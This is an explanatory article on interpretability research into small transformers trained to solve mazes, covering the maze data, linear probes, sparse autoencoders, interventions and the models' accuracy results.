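# Causal world models in transformers trained to solve mazes

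## The maze task, the models and the basic concepts

A maze-solving transformer is a small neural network of the same type as those behind chatbots. It takes a description of a maze as a sequence of symbols, not a picture, and outputs the path from a start cell to a target cell. Researchers train such networks to find out whether a system that only continues sequences also forms a "world model", an internal map of what the sequences describe, and whether it uses that map to produce its answers.

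Most of the evidence comes from two papers. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, studied two models named hallway and jirpy, and used simple classifiers to reconstruct mazes from jirpy's internal state. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two later models, Stan and Terry, and changed the paths they produced by editing individual internal features. The papers share some authors and belong to the same line of work.

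### Origin of the project

That work began in AI Safety Camp, a research programme on reducing the risks of AI. According to *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, a participant's page, the project was called "Understanding Search in Transformers" and was part of the March to June 2023 cohort. "Search" here means comparing several possible courses of action by where they lead and then choosing one. Michael Ivanitskiy, who led the project and was then a doctoral student in applied mathematics, explained the safety motive in his proposal, *Understanding Search in Transformers*. A network that searches may have a goal that matches the intended one on familiar inputs but differs from it when the inputs change. Researchers who can locate the search process might be able to identify the goal or replace it.

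Ivanitskiy had already tried a harder case at the AI safety company Conjecture, where he looked for search in a fairly large transformer trained on human chess games. This was more ambitious than the team had expected, partly because nobody had settled what "finding search" would mean. He therefore proposed a toy task for the camp. By "toy" he meant that the task has known solutions, so a program can generate the training data and check every answer.

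He also argued that mazes in particular should require internal search, because when two plausible routes leave the starting cell, a model that reliably writes the correct first step must in some sense have solved the whole maze before it writes anything. Good performance alone does not establish search, however, since a rule of thumb such as "take the branch that points towards the target" picks the right route in many mazes without comparing routes. UnSearch's *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a follow-up proposal, presents the link between robust maze solving and internal search as a belief, not a result. The two core papers mostly address the prior question of whether the model has a map on which any search could run.

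*maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) points out that mazes make a good testbed because finding the shortest path through one is a solved problem. Unlike with ordinary text, the researcher knows what a correct internal map would contain, down to each wall, and can compare the model's vectors with it entry by entry.

### How the mazes arise

All four models were trained on mazes made with maze-dataset, a Python library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues built for this research and described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023). The library generates mazes on a square grid, solves them, and converts them into images or text. Other groups have since used it. For example, *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) uses 100,000 mazes for each grid size from 5×5 to 30×30.

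The main generation method is randomized depth-first search, which maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* documents step by step. The algorithm starts with walls between all neighbouring cells and marks one cell as visited. From the current cell, it picks a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between them, and moves there. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, the algorithm backtracks to the most recent cell that still has one and continues from there. Each new cell joins the maze through exactly one opening, so a maze of *n* cells has *n* − 1 connections (open passages between neighbours) and no loops. In such a maze, called a tree maze, exactly one path joins any two cells, so every maze has exactly one correct answer.

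A few settings change the structure of the mazes, and the four models were not all trained on mazes with the same settings. Limiting the number of accessible cells or the depth of the tree produces a sparse maze, with part of the grid walled off. If the algorithm can never return to an earlier cell, it produces a single corridor, which the 2023 paper calls a "forkless" maze. Percolation opens additional walls at random, which creates loops. In its percolation tests, the 2023 team gave each possible connection a 10 per cent chance of being open regardless of the tree.

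The library picks two different cells at random from the maze's connected part as the origin and target, then computes the shortest path between them with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm.

### A worked example

The following 3×3 maze is an example, with cells numbered by row and column from the top left. S marks the origin (0,0) and T the target (2,0).

```
+---+---+---+
| S         |
+---+---+   +
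|   |   |   |
+   +   +   +
| T         |
+---+---+---+
```

A 3×3 grid has twelve pairs of neighbouring cells. In this maze, eight of the pairs have a connection: (0,0)-(0,1), (0,1)-(0,2), (0,2)-(1,2), (1,2)-(2,2), (2,2)-(2,1), (2,1)-(2,0), (2,0)-(1,0) and (2,1)-(1,1). The other four have a wall. A complete map of the maze therefore consists of twelve yes-or-no facts, and a map of a 7×7 maze consists of 84.

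The target is two cells below the origin, but a wall blocks the direct way down. The path is therefore (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1), (2,0), which is seven cells and six steps. It has one fork, at (2,1), where a wrong turn leads into the dead end at (1,1).

To feed this maze to a transformer, the library turns it into tokens, the units that such a network reads and writes. The sequence has four parts. First comes the adjacency list, which names every connection in random order:

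```
(2,1) ↔ (1,1) ;   (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ;   (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ;   (2,0) ↔ (1,0) ;
(0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;   (2,1) ↔ (2,2) ;   (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ;   (2,0) ↔ (2,1) ;
```

Each entry takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, the other cell and a closing semicolon. The list has eight entries, so it takes 32 tokens. The origin, target and path follow the list, and a pair of marker tokens encloses each of the four parts. The eight markers, two endpoints and seven path cells bring the whole training sequence to 49 tokens.

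The text does not explicitly represent the maze's walls or geometry. A wall is a connection missing from the list, so to treat the way from (0,0) down to (1,0) as blocked, the model has to account for that connection's absence from all eight entries. Each cell has a single token, and nothing in the vocabulary marks (0,0) as closer to (0,1) than to (2,2). The coordinates are labels for human readers, and arbitrary names would work equally well for the model.

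The order of the list doesn't help either. Eight entries have 40,320 possible orders, and since either cell of a pair can come first, this one small maze has more than ten million possible adjacency lists. A model can learn which cells are next to each other only by seeing the same pairs connected across many mazes. The model hallway learned some of the geometry this way. The 2023 team found that after training, its vectors for nearby cells were closer together than those for cells further apart, although only over short distances.

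The models are trained to predict the next token in a sequence. Training adjusts a model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The 2023 team trained hallway on every token of the sequence, including the unpredictable adjacency list, and jirpy only on the tokens of the path. To test a model, the researchers supply everything up to the start of the path and let the model generate the rest one token at a time, always taking the most probable token, until it produces the marker that ends the path. The generated path is called a rollout. Nothing in the set-up prevents a rollout from passing through a wall or jumping across the grid, so a model that respects the walls has learned to do so.

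### Inside a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width (128 for hallway, 512 for Stan and Terry). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each of these components reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The running sum at a given position is called the residual stream. Researchers look there first for a map of the maze because every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

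An attention head does two separable jobs, choosing which earlier positions to draw on and determining what to copy from them. Leaving aside rescaling and constant terms, its output at position *i* is

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where *x_j* is the residual stream vector at position *j*, *a_ij* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* (the shares add up to 1), and *W_OV* is a trained matrix that determines what the head copies. The shares come from a comparison: the head computes a "query" vector at position *i* and a "key" vector at every position up to *i*, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the share. A head that, at each semicolon, gave all its attention to the two cells just before it would leave a record of that connection at the semicolon.

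The sum runs only over positions up to *i* because this type of transformer cannot use later tokens. In the 3×3 example, the vector at the first semicolon can hold information about only one connection. No single vector can hold information about all eight until the end of the adjacency list.

Apart from this one-way rule, attention ignores token order, so the model needs another way to represent each token's position. With learned positional embeddings, the model adds a trained vector for each position to the token's vector at the start. The residual stream then carries information about both position and the maze. Rotary positional embeddings rotate the queries and keys inside each head by an angle that grows with position, without adding anything to the residual stream. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. Stan uses learned embeddings and Terry uses rotary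 ones, and this difference affects how the models store connections and how they handle longer lists.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The residual stream is a vector of hundreds of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need tools to find a representation of the maze in it. The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number by a trained weight, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. To train a probe to detect a wall below (0,0), a researcher collects vectors from many mazes, labels each one by whether the wall is there, and fits the weights to these examples. If the probe is then correct on new mazes, the vector contains that information in an easily accessible form. A probe does not show whether the model uses the information, and it detects only the feature it was trained to detect.

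A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such question in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a residual stream vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d_k* is a learned direction, and *f_k* is the strength of that direction at a given token. These directions are the features. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. The SAEs for Stan and Terry break vectors of 512 numbers into 2,048 features. They use more features than numbers because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more facts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap. Spies and colleagues hoped that an SAE would separate the overlapping directions, so that one feature might represent one connection.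 The method still depends on some assumptions, because the SAE's features are unlabelled and the team had to train classifiers on the known mazes to find out which features corresponded to which connections.

Researchers use interventions to test whether the model uses what it stores, which neither tool can show. They change an internal vector while the model is running and observe what happens to the output. For example, suppose an SAE has a feature for the connection (0,0)-(1,0), which the 3×3 maze lacks. A researcher switches this feature on inside the model without changing the prompt. If the model uses the feature to choose its path, it should now go straight down from (0,0) through (1,0) to (2,0), in two steps instead of six. If it still takes the longer path, that single failure could mean either that the feature plays no part in the choice or that the edit was too weak to matter.

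### What counts as a world model

Spies and colleagues take their definition of world models from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024), who describe them as "structure-preserving, causally efficacious representations of properties of [a model's] input domain". A representation is structure-preserving if it reflects how the domain is organised, which for a maze means which cells connect to which, and causally efficacious if the model uses it to produce its output. Probes and SAEs provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions provide evidence about the second. If a maze can be read perfectly from a model's internal representation, but editing that representation doesn't change the model's path, the model has no world model by this definition.

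Spies and colleagues also set a modest standard by requiring a representation to preserve structure only as far as the task requires. They acknowledge that no definition of a world model is universally accepted, and the studies of Othello models show how much can depend on the choice of definition.

### The four models

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads per layer | Parameters | Training mazes | Positional embedding |
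|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 6 | 128 | 4 | about 1.2 million | 3 million forkless mazes | learned |
| jirpy | 12 | 256 | 16 | about 9.6 million | 5 million sparse mazes of varying size, with forks | learned |
| Stan | 6 | 512 | 8 | 19.2 million | tree mazes: full 5×5 and sparse 6×6, placed in a 7×7 grid | learned |
| Terry | 6 | 512 | 4 | 19.0 million | same as Stan | rotary |

In this table, a "full" maze still has walls, but its paths reach every cell. Spies and colleagues placed Stan's and Terry's smaller mazes in a 7×7 grid so that all 49 cell tokens would occur in training and the team could later try the models on full 7×7 mazes, which neither had seen. They chose Stan and Terry from a large sweep of models because each was the best solver with its type of positional embedding. Both solve more than 90% of mazes.

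The parameter counts in the table come from the main text of the 2023 paper. The paper's appendix swaps them, giving 9.64 million to hallway, the smaller model, and 1.24 million to jirpy. The models' layers and widths support the main text, since a standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, not counting its embeddings, which gives 1.18 million for hallway and 9.44 million for jirpy. A poster by the same authors, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, also matches the main text. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether jirpy went through its training data once or six times. The 2023 paper says only that its models share the architecture of GPT, which uses learned positional embeddings, and the later paper describes the earlier models the same way.

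Nobody has run every test on any one of these models. The probe results for whole mazes come from jirpy, and to a lesser extent hallway, while the SAE features and the interventions on them come from Stan and Terry. Findings from different models can support one another, but it would be a mistake to combine them as if they described a single network.

Both core papers are workshop papers. The first appeared at UniReps, a workshop at the 2023 machine learning conference NeurIPS. Its published version, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024), has a slightly different title, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. Spies and colleagues posted the second as a preprint in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. The website of ICLR, another machine learning conference, lists it as a poster in the workshop "World Models: Understanding, Modelling and Scaling".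 The library has gone through journal review, and the *Journal of Open Source Software* published its description in October 2025.

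## Behaviour: how well the models solve mazes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues gave each rollout from hallway and jirpy three scores, because a model that can write any cell after any other may stop in the wrong place, enter a dead end, or reach the target by an impossible route. A rollout is "exactly correct" if it follows the shortest path. It is "valid" if every step follows a connection between cells, even if the path backtracks. It has "reached the target" if its last cell is the target, whatever the route.

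In the 3×3 example, the seven-cell path passes on all three scores. A rollout that enters the dead end at (1,1), turns back and continues to (2,0) is valid and reaches the target, but it is not exactly correct. A rollout that goes straight down from (0,0) through (1,0) to (2,0) crosses a wall, so it passes only on the third score, reaching the target. Mazes with loops can have several shortest paths, but the library supplies only one, so for these mazes the share of exactly correct rollouts is a lower bound on the share that follow a shortest path.

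The team also tested single-token predictions by giving the model the correct path up to a chosen point and checking whether its most probable next token was right. Every earlier step is correct in this test, whereas in a rollout the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so comparing the two can show whether a model fails everywhere or only at a few critical steps.

### Reaching the target through walls

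The rollout scores below are percentages of 256 held-out mazes of each kind, with one rollout per maze.

| Test mazes | Model | Exactly correct | Valid | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 tree | jirpy | 82.4 | 84.0 | 99.2 |
| 6×6 tree | hallway | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.5 |
| 6×6 with loops | jirpy | 70.7 | 87.1 | 100.0 |
| 6×6 with loops | hallway | 24.2 | 49.6 | 92.6 |
| 6×6 forkless | jirpy | 38.7 | 53.5 | 64.5 |
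| 6×6 forkless | hallway | 38.3 | 54.3 | 87.1 |
| 7×7 tree | jirpy | 29.3 | 29.7 | 98.4 |
| 7×7 tree | hallway | 36.7 | 41.4 | 76.6 |
| 7×7 with loops | jirpy | 21.1 | 26.6 | 98.4 |
| 7×7 with loops | hallway | 17.6 | 74.2 | 28.9 |

On 6×6 tree mazes, jirpy ended at the target in 254 of 256 rollouts, but only 215 rollouts were valid and 211 exactly correct. At least 39 rollouts therefore reached the target after an impossible step, such as one through a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the usual faulty output as an invalid path followed by the target cell and the end marker. In some of their examples, the path runs into a dead end and continues to the target anyway.

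Tree mazes have no loops, which helps to explain this. After a wrong turn, no legal way forward leads to the target, so the model can only turn back, stop short or cross a wall. Every path in jirpy's training data was a shortest path, so none turned back and all ended at the target. Crossing a wall may therefore have departed least from the patterns jirpy had learned. Only four of its rollouts were valid but not exactly correct, which means it almost never turned back.

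In a maze with loops, a model can make a milder error by reaching the goal on a legal path that is longer than the shortest one. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) found that 31 of a different maze-solving model's 33 wrong answers were of this kind. On 6×6 mazes with loops, 87.1% of jirpy's rollouts were valid and 70.7% were exactly correct, although some of the difference may come from mazes with more than one shortest path.

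In the published table of 7×7 results, the header lists tree mazes before mazes with loops, but the caption reverses the order. The scores suggest that the header is right. In a tree maze, a valid rollout that is not exactly correct must turn back or stop short, so the scores for valid and exactly correct rollouts should be close. In the column that the header labels as tree mazes, they differ by 0.4 percentage points for jirpy and 4.7 for hallway. In the other column, they differ by 5.5 and 56.6 points.

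On 7×7 tree mazes, jirpy's share of exactly correct rollouts fell to 29.3% if the header's order is right, or 21.1% if the caption's is. Either way, it still reached the target in 98.4% of rollouts, but at least 176 of the 256 rollouts broke the rules of the maze before ending there. The team points out that jirpy's training mazes were dense only within 6×6 parts of the grid.

A model can also stay within the passages but fail to reach the target. On 7×7 mazes with loops, hallway produced valid paths in 74.2% of cases but reached the target in only 28.9%.

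Hallway trained only on corridors, so its low scores on tree mazes are expected. Its 38.3% on 6×6 forkless mazes, the kind it trained on, is harder to explain. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that the short prompts of small mazes may have been unlike its training data, but its exact score on 7×7 forkless mazes was no better, at 36.3%. Jirpy also did far worse on 6×6 forkless mazes than on 6×6 tree mazes, although a corridor offers fewer chances to go wrong. A model's score evidently depends on how closely the type of maze resembles its training data, as well as on how hard the route is to find.

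### The first step

The single-token tests show where jirpy's paths usually go wrong. Scores are again percentages, and a "middle cell" is a randomly chosen cell of the path between its two ends.

| Token to predict | jirpy, 6×6 tree | jirpy, 7×7 tree | hallway, 6×6 forkless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the path | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Origin | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| First step from the origin | 86.7 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
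| Middle cell | 99.2 | 88.7 | 97.3 |
| Target, as last cell | 100.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Marker that closes the path | 99.6 | 100.0 | 86.7 |

In every column, accuracy is lowest on the first step. On 6×6 tree mazes, jirpy got the first step wrong in 34 of 256 cases, and 45 of its rollouts were not exactly correct. If both tests used the same mazes, a wrong first step accounts for about three quarters of the failed rollouts.

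The first step also requires the most planning, as Ivanitskiy argued when he proposed the task. In a corridor, the next cell is the connected neighbour that the path has not just come from, but at the origin, no previous cell rules out a direction. Later forks also require a choice, but most cells on a path are not forks, so a random middle cell often requires none. Some origins require none either, such as that of the 3×3 example, which has only one connection. The 86.7% therefore includes some easy cases, and jirpy's accuracy is probably lower where the origin has more than one connection.

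Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why ordinary training might teach this step poorly. They studied a "path-star" graph, in which several arms lead out from a central start node and one of them ends at the goal. As in the maze task, the prompt contains an adjacency list, a start and a goal, and the model must write the path. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Given the first node of the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list. It can then easily predict nearly all of the answer without planning, which leaves the first choice as the only training signal for learning to plan.

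In these experiments, transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed to learn the task, even on graphs of the kind they had trained on. Yet the task has a simple solution, which is to trace the single path back from the goal to the start and then write it in reverse.

The maze models did better than this. Jirpy's accuracy of 86.7% shows that it learned something about which way to go from next-token training. One possible reason is that random mazes vary in difficulty. Some targets are only a step or two from the origin, which could give the model easy cases to learn from before it can handle long routes. The arms of a path-star graph are all the same length, so none of them provides an easier case.

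Bachmann and Nagarajan had some success training models to predict several future tokens at once without seeing the earlier parts of the answer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this method did not work consistently, but still counts the result as evidence against teacher forcing. The evidence for mazes is more encouraging. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, models trained to predict several steps forwards and backwards solved considerably more mazes than models of equal size trained only on the next token.

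Small errors at later steps can also add up. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, then it writes a path of *L* tokens without error with a probability of about

$$(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

On 6×6 tree mazes, jirpy's middle-cell accuracy was 99.2%, so it would get ten such steps all correct about 92% of the time. On 7×7 tree mazes, its accuracy was 88.7%, which lowers that figure to 30%. On the larger mazes, jirpy thus chose the wrong first step more often and also followed the path less reliably afterwards.

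Bachmann and Nagarajan warn that accumulated errors of this kind do not show that a model has failed to learn the task, because it may have a good plan but carry it out imperfectly. Jirpy's accuracy on held-out tree mazes stayed roughly constant as paths grew longer, which suggests that accumulated errors were not its main problem there. This is not evidence that jirpy planned, because a simple baseline that followed corridors and chose at random at each fork showed the same pattern. By contrast, hallway solved some very short mazes and struggled with longer ones.

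### Stan, Terry and longer mazes

Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. Each was the best of its kind in a large sweep, so neither is typical of models trained this way. Spies and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each model but not how many of its paths were valid, so it is unclear whether the rare failures involved crossing walls, as jirpy's did.

The two figures are not directly comparable with jirpy's 82.4% either, because Stan and Terry were tested on held-out mazes similar in length to their training mazes, while jirpy was tested on 6×6 tree mazes. The choice of test makes a large difference. On a poster about the 2023 models, the team reports that the best of them exceeded 95% on the validation set, well above jirpy's score on the 6×6 test.

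Spies and colleagues then gave every model in the sweep mazes with more connections than any in its training data. Only models with rotary embeddings, not those with learned embeddings, generalised at all. This does not mean that every rotary model could solve these mazes, or that any solved them as well as familiar ones.

The models' different position embeddings may explain this. A full 5×5 tree maze has 24 connections, so its adjacency list takes 96 tokens, while a full 7×7 tree maze has 48 connections and needs 192. The longer prompt puts connections at positions where none appeared during Stan's training, so Stan could not have learned to process them there. Terry's rotary embeddings depend only on the distance between tokens, and the two cells of a connection are always one and three places before its semicolon, wherever the connection appears in the list.

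Stan's attention goes wrong as the list of connections grows. In an example 6×6 maze, three of its first-layer heads attended from each semicolon to positions one or three back, which hold the cells of the connection that the semicolon closes. After about position 100, they attended five or seven positions back instead, to the cells of the previous connection. This change comes soon after where the list for a full 5×5 maze would end.

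This may also be partly why jirpy did so poorly on 7×7 mazes, since it too uses learned embeddings. The 7×7 test cannot show whether this is so, because the larger mazes differ from jirpy's training mazes in layout as well as list length. For Stan, at least, the prompt seems to be a large part of the problem, since Spies and colleagues could sometimes make Stan use an extra connection by adding it directly to the model's internal representation.

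### Two explanations for a wall-crossing path

Suppose a model solving the 3×3 example writes (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), which goes straight down through the wall. Its internal map may wrongly connect (0,0) and (1,0), or the map may be correct but overridden by a later stage of the computation that favours the cell nearest the target. Both faults produce the same path, so we cannot tell from the path alone which one occurred.

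The single-token scores give some support to the second explanation. Given the correct path up to that point, jirpy predicted 99.2% of middle cells correctly on 6×6 tree mazes, which would be difficult if its map were full of errors. In a rollout, however, a wrong first step puts the model on a path unlike any in its training data, where every path led to the target. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch between training and use can cause errors to compound. A model with an accurate map could therefore start crossing walls only after it had taken a wrong step. But predicting the next cell of a correct path requires only the connections around the current cell, so a high score does not show that the rest of the map is right.

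The same problem arises with taxi routes, where a model's mistakes don't necessarily mean that its map is poor. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a highly faithful internal map of Manhattan in a transformer trained on random walks through its streets. To tell whether a maze model has a bad map or uses a good one badly, researchers need to read the map from the model's internal vectors before the model writes the first step.

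## Linear probes: reading the whole maze from one token

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for jirpy's map of the maze at PATH_START, the token that marks the start of the path. At this point the model has received the whole maze, the origin and the target, but has not yet output any steps. Linear probes recovered most of the maze's walls from the 256 numbers of the residual stream at this one token.

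### One probe for each side of each cell

For a maze of *m* × *m* cells, the team trained four probes per cell, one for each side, and repeated this for every layer. A probe predicts a wall when

$$R_l \cdot p_l(x, y, \text{dir}) > 0.5$$

where *R_l* is the vector at PATH_START in layer *l*, and *p_l*(*x*, *y*, dir) holds the weights of that layer's probe for one side of the cell (*x*, *y*). If a wall counts as 1 and an opening as 0 when the probe is trained, 0.5 is the midpoint. The team took the approach from Neel Nanda's work on a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

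The 3×3 example would need 36 probes per layer. Suppose the probe for the lower side of (0,0) gives 0.8, which correctly predicts a wall. The probe for the upper side of (1,0) tests the same wall from below, but it has its own weights, so their predictions can differ. Of the 36 probes, 24 form such pairs, and the other 12 test the outer wall. A 6×6 maze needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for all 12 of jirpy's layers.

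### How the maze gets to PATH_START

PATH_START is the same token in every prompt, so its initial vector contains nothing about the passages of a particular maze. Its position depends on the length of the adjacency list, which gives the number of connections but not where they are. The locations can only reach PATH_START through attention, which can draw on the whole adjacency list because the list comes earlier in the prompt. If probes can read the whole maze from the token's vector, attention must have moved that information there.

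One round of attention would probably not be enough to collect the maze's connections at PATH_START. A head there adds up vectors from earlier positions, and if those vectors represent single cells, the sum mainly encodes how often each cell occurs in the list. In the 3×3 example, (0,0) occurs once, so it has one connection, but the count does not determine whether that connection leads right or down. An earlier layer has to combine the two cells of each connection before a later layer can carry the result to PATH_START.

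Jirpy doesn't need the map to predict the token directly after PATH_START, because that token is the origin, which the prompt states. The first real choice comes one token later. A map stored at PATH_START helps only if later positions retrieve it through attention. Training can encourage this, because it adjusts what the model computes at earlier positions to reduce errors on later path tokens. Probes alone cannot show whether later positions retrieve the map.

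### Results for jirpy

Ivanitskiy and colleagues averaged the probes' accuracy over all cells and directions in 15,000 mazes. The average was highest at layer 2 and declined in later layers. Jirpy had the highest probe accuracy in the team's sweep, in which several other models exceeded 90%, so its best average must also be above 90%.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then used the layer-2 probes to redraw four randomly chosen mazes, each from a single vector. They coloured the walls to show which ones the probes had predicted correctly, missed or wrongly added. They state on their poster that they did not cherry-pick the examples.

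The decline after layer 2 may occur because the later layers overwrite part of the map as they turn the vector at PATH_START into a prediction of the origin. Alternatively, they may keep the map but store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A second method, the Tuned Lens, indicated similar timing. For each layer, it trains a linear transformation to estimate the final layer's vector from that layer's vector, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied this to the path cells of 50 jirpy rollouts. After the first layer, the vectors contained considerable information about whether the next token would be a cell. After layer 2, the cells connected to the current one became more probable relative to neighbours in general. The walls therefore begin to affect jirpy's provisional predictions at about the depth where the probes decode them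 most accurately. This is consistent with jirpy using the map, but the predictions could also draw directly on the connections stored elsewhere in the prompt.

### What constant guesses achieve

An accuracy above 90% means little unless we know how well a probe could do by ignoring the vector. The 2023 paper gives no such baseline, but we can work it out by counting.

A 6×6 grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells. In a full tree maze, 35 of these pairs are connected and 25 are separated by a wall. The 144 probes test each pair twice, once from each side, and the 24 outer sides of the grid once each. The outer walls never vary, so those 24 probes are right if they always predict "wall". Ivanitskiy and colleagues attribute the very high accuracy at the edges of the grid to this effect. If the other 120 probes always predict "no wall", 70 of them are right. Constant predictions are therefore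 right for 94 of the 144 probes, or about 65%.

The figure depends heavily on the type of maze. The same count for two sparser mazes gives higher baselines, because most pairs then have a wall:

| 6×6 maze | Connections | Better constant guess for inner pairs | Probes right, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree maze | 35 | no wall | 94 (65%) |
| Tree maze with 20 accessible cells | 19 | wall | 106 (74%) |
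| Corridor of 10 cells | 9 | wall | 126 (88%) |

On full tree mazes, an average probe accuracy of 90% would still be much better than guessing. If the outer-wall probes are always right, the remaining probes must be right 88% of the time to reach that average, compared with 58% for a constant guess. On short corridors, 90% would be barely better than guessing.

The claim that the vector can "faithfully reconstruct the entire maze" sets a higher standard than the average does, because one wrong connection spoils the reconstruction. If the probes are right about each of the 60 pairs with probability *p*, and errors are independent, they get a whole maze right with probability

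$$p^{60}$$

This is about 0.2% for *p* = 0.90, 5% for *p* = 0.95 and 55% for *p* = 0.99. Errors may cluster in a few difficult mazes, leaving more of the others without mistakes. Even so, an average in the low or middle nineties would mean that most redrawn mazes contain at least one mistake. The 2023 paper reports the average accuracy per wall, not the share of mazes that the probes reconstruct perfectly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), by contrast, scores some of its probes on a Sudoku model by exact match, which requires all nine answers about a cell to be right.

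A wall wrongly added to the map of a tree maze cuts off the target only if it lies on the route. A map with 95% accuracy would preserve all the connections of a ten-step route about 60% of the time. Jirpy solved 82.4% of 6×6 tree mazes exactly, although many of those routes may have been shorter than ten steps. If its map were no more than 95% accurate, jirpy would probably need to look up some connections in the adjacency list as it went along.

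Two further controls would help to interpret the accuracy, and the 2023 paper reports neither. One is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which shows how accurate it can be when there is nothing to learn. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of transformers that follow chains of links through a permutation, subtracts the accuracy on shuffled labels from the accuracy on real ones and counts a state as decodable only if the difference is at least 0.5. That threshold would be too strict for walls. A constant guess about the inner pairs of a full tree maze is already right 58% of the time, so the difference could hardly exceed 0.42.

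The other control is to probe an untrained copy of the model. Even random attention mixes information from the prompt into later tokens, and a probe may extract some of it. The maze team's measurements during training partly address this concern.

### Models without a readable map

Jirpy came from a sweep of models that differed in size and training time. The best models had a maze representation that linear probes could read, but some models performed well without one. Among five accurate models whose probes exceeded 90%, the probes worked best on layer 2 in four models and on layer 3 in the fifth. Models that solved mazes poorly often developed their clearest representation in later layers, and their probes never exceeded 80%. Width and training time were the only settings that seemed to correlate with performance, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered those correlations too weak for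 firm conclusions.

Some models solve mazes well without a map that linear probes can read at PATH_START, so the task does not require one. These models may encode the maze in a way that linear probes cannot read, or leave the connections spread over the adjacency list and retrieve them when needed. A failed probe at PATH_START also does not rule out a map at other tokens.

Hallway, too, never developed a clear linear map. In their poster, the team attributes this to its task, since hallway learned to follow corridors, not to solve mazes. This is plausible, because following a corridor requires only the connections of the current cell, so assembling the whole maze before starting wouldn't help. But hallway is also half as wide as jirpy, has half as many layers, and was trained on the adjacency list as well as the path. Isolating the effect of the task would require training otherwise identical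 models on corridors and on mazes with forks.

### Geometry in the cell embeddings

The probes read the layout of one particular maze. The models also learned something about the grid that all the mazes share, and stored it in the embeddings, the vectors they first turn each token into.

To measure how closely the trained embeddings reflect the grid, Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared the Manhattan distance between each pair of cells, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them, with the same kind of distance between the cells' embeddings, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. In the hallway model, the two correlated over short distances.

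The team's research plan, *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, had predicted that a model would need to encode which cells are close together, and cited early models that jumped over walls as a sign that models do this. In the 3×3 example, a jump from (0,0) to (1,0) crosses a wall, but the two cells are adjacent on the grid.

It makes sense that the correlation is limited to short distances, since only neighbouring cells ever form a connection. The embeddings cannot encode the walls of a particular maze, because the embedding of (0,0) is the same in every prompt. Only the later layers can compute which neighbours are connected in a given maze. Hallway therefore has spatially organised embeddings but no clear map at PATH_START.

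### The map and the skill appear together

To find out when the map forms, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained new sets of probes on saved copies of jirpy and hallway from different stages of training. In jirpy, probe accuracy rose most when maze-solving performance improved most sharply. The abstract of the published version describes the same pattern as a "sharp increase in generalization performance" that coincides with the formation of the representations.

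The team relates this to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples rises abruptly during training, in well-known cases long after the network has fitted its training examples. Earlier research had linked the jump to the network forming a structured internal representation that lets it solve the task in general instead of by memory. The 2023 paper cautiously calls its own finding "grokking-like". Jirpy trained on five million mazes and saw each at most six times, so it had less opportunity to memorise than the small networks in which researchers first observed grokking.

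The curves also help make up for the missing untrained control. If the probes worked because of random mixing of the prompt, they should have worked about as well at the start of training as at the end. Instead, they improved greatly, which shows that training made the walls much easier to read.

The curves could rise together because the map helped jirpy find routes, because training improved the map and route-finding separately, or because the map is a by-product of computations that find routes in some other way. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it includes only one successful model, so it does not show that the map made jirpy better at mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive but incomplete evidence" for a causal role.

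### Readable information that a model does not use

Later studies of other transformers show that this caution is warranted. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract a digit from a number written in another base. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the model must output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

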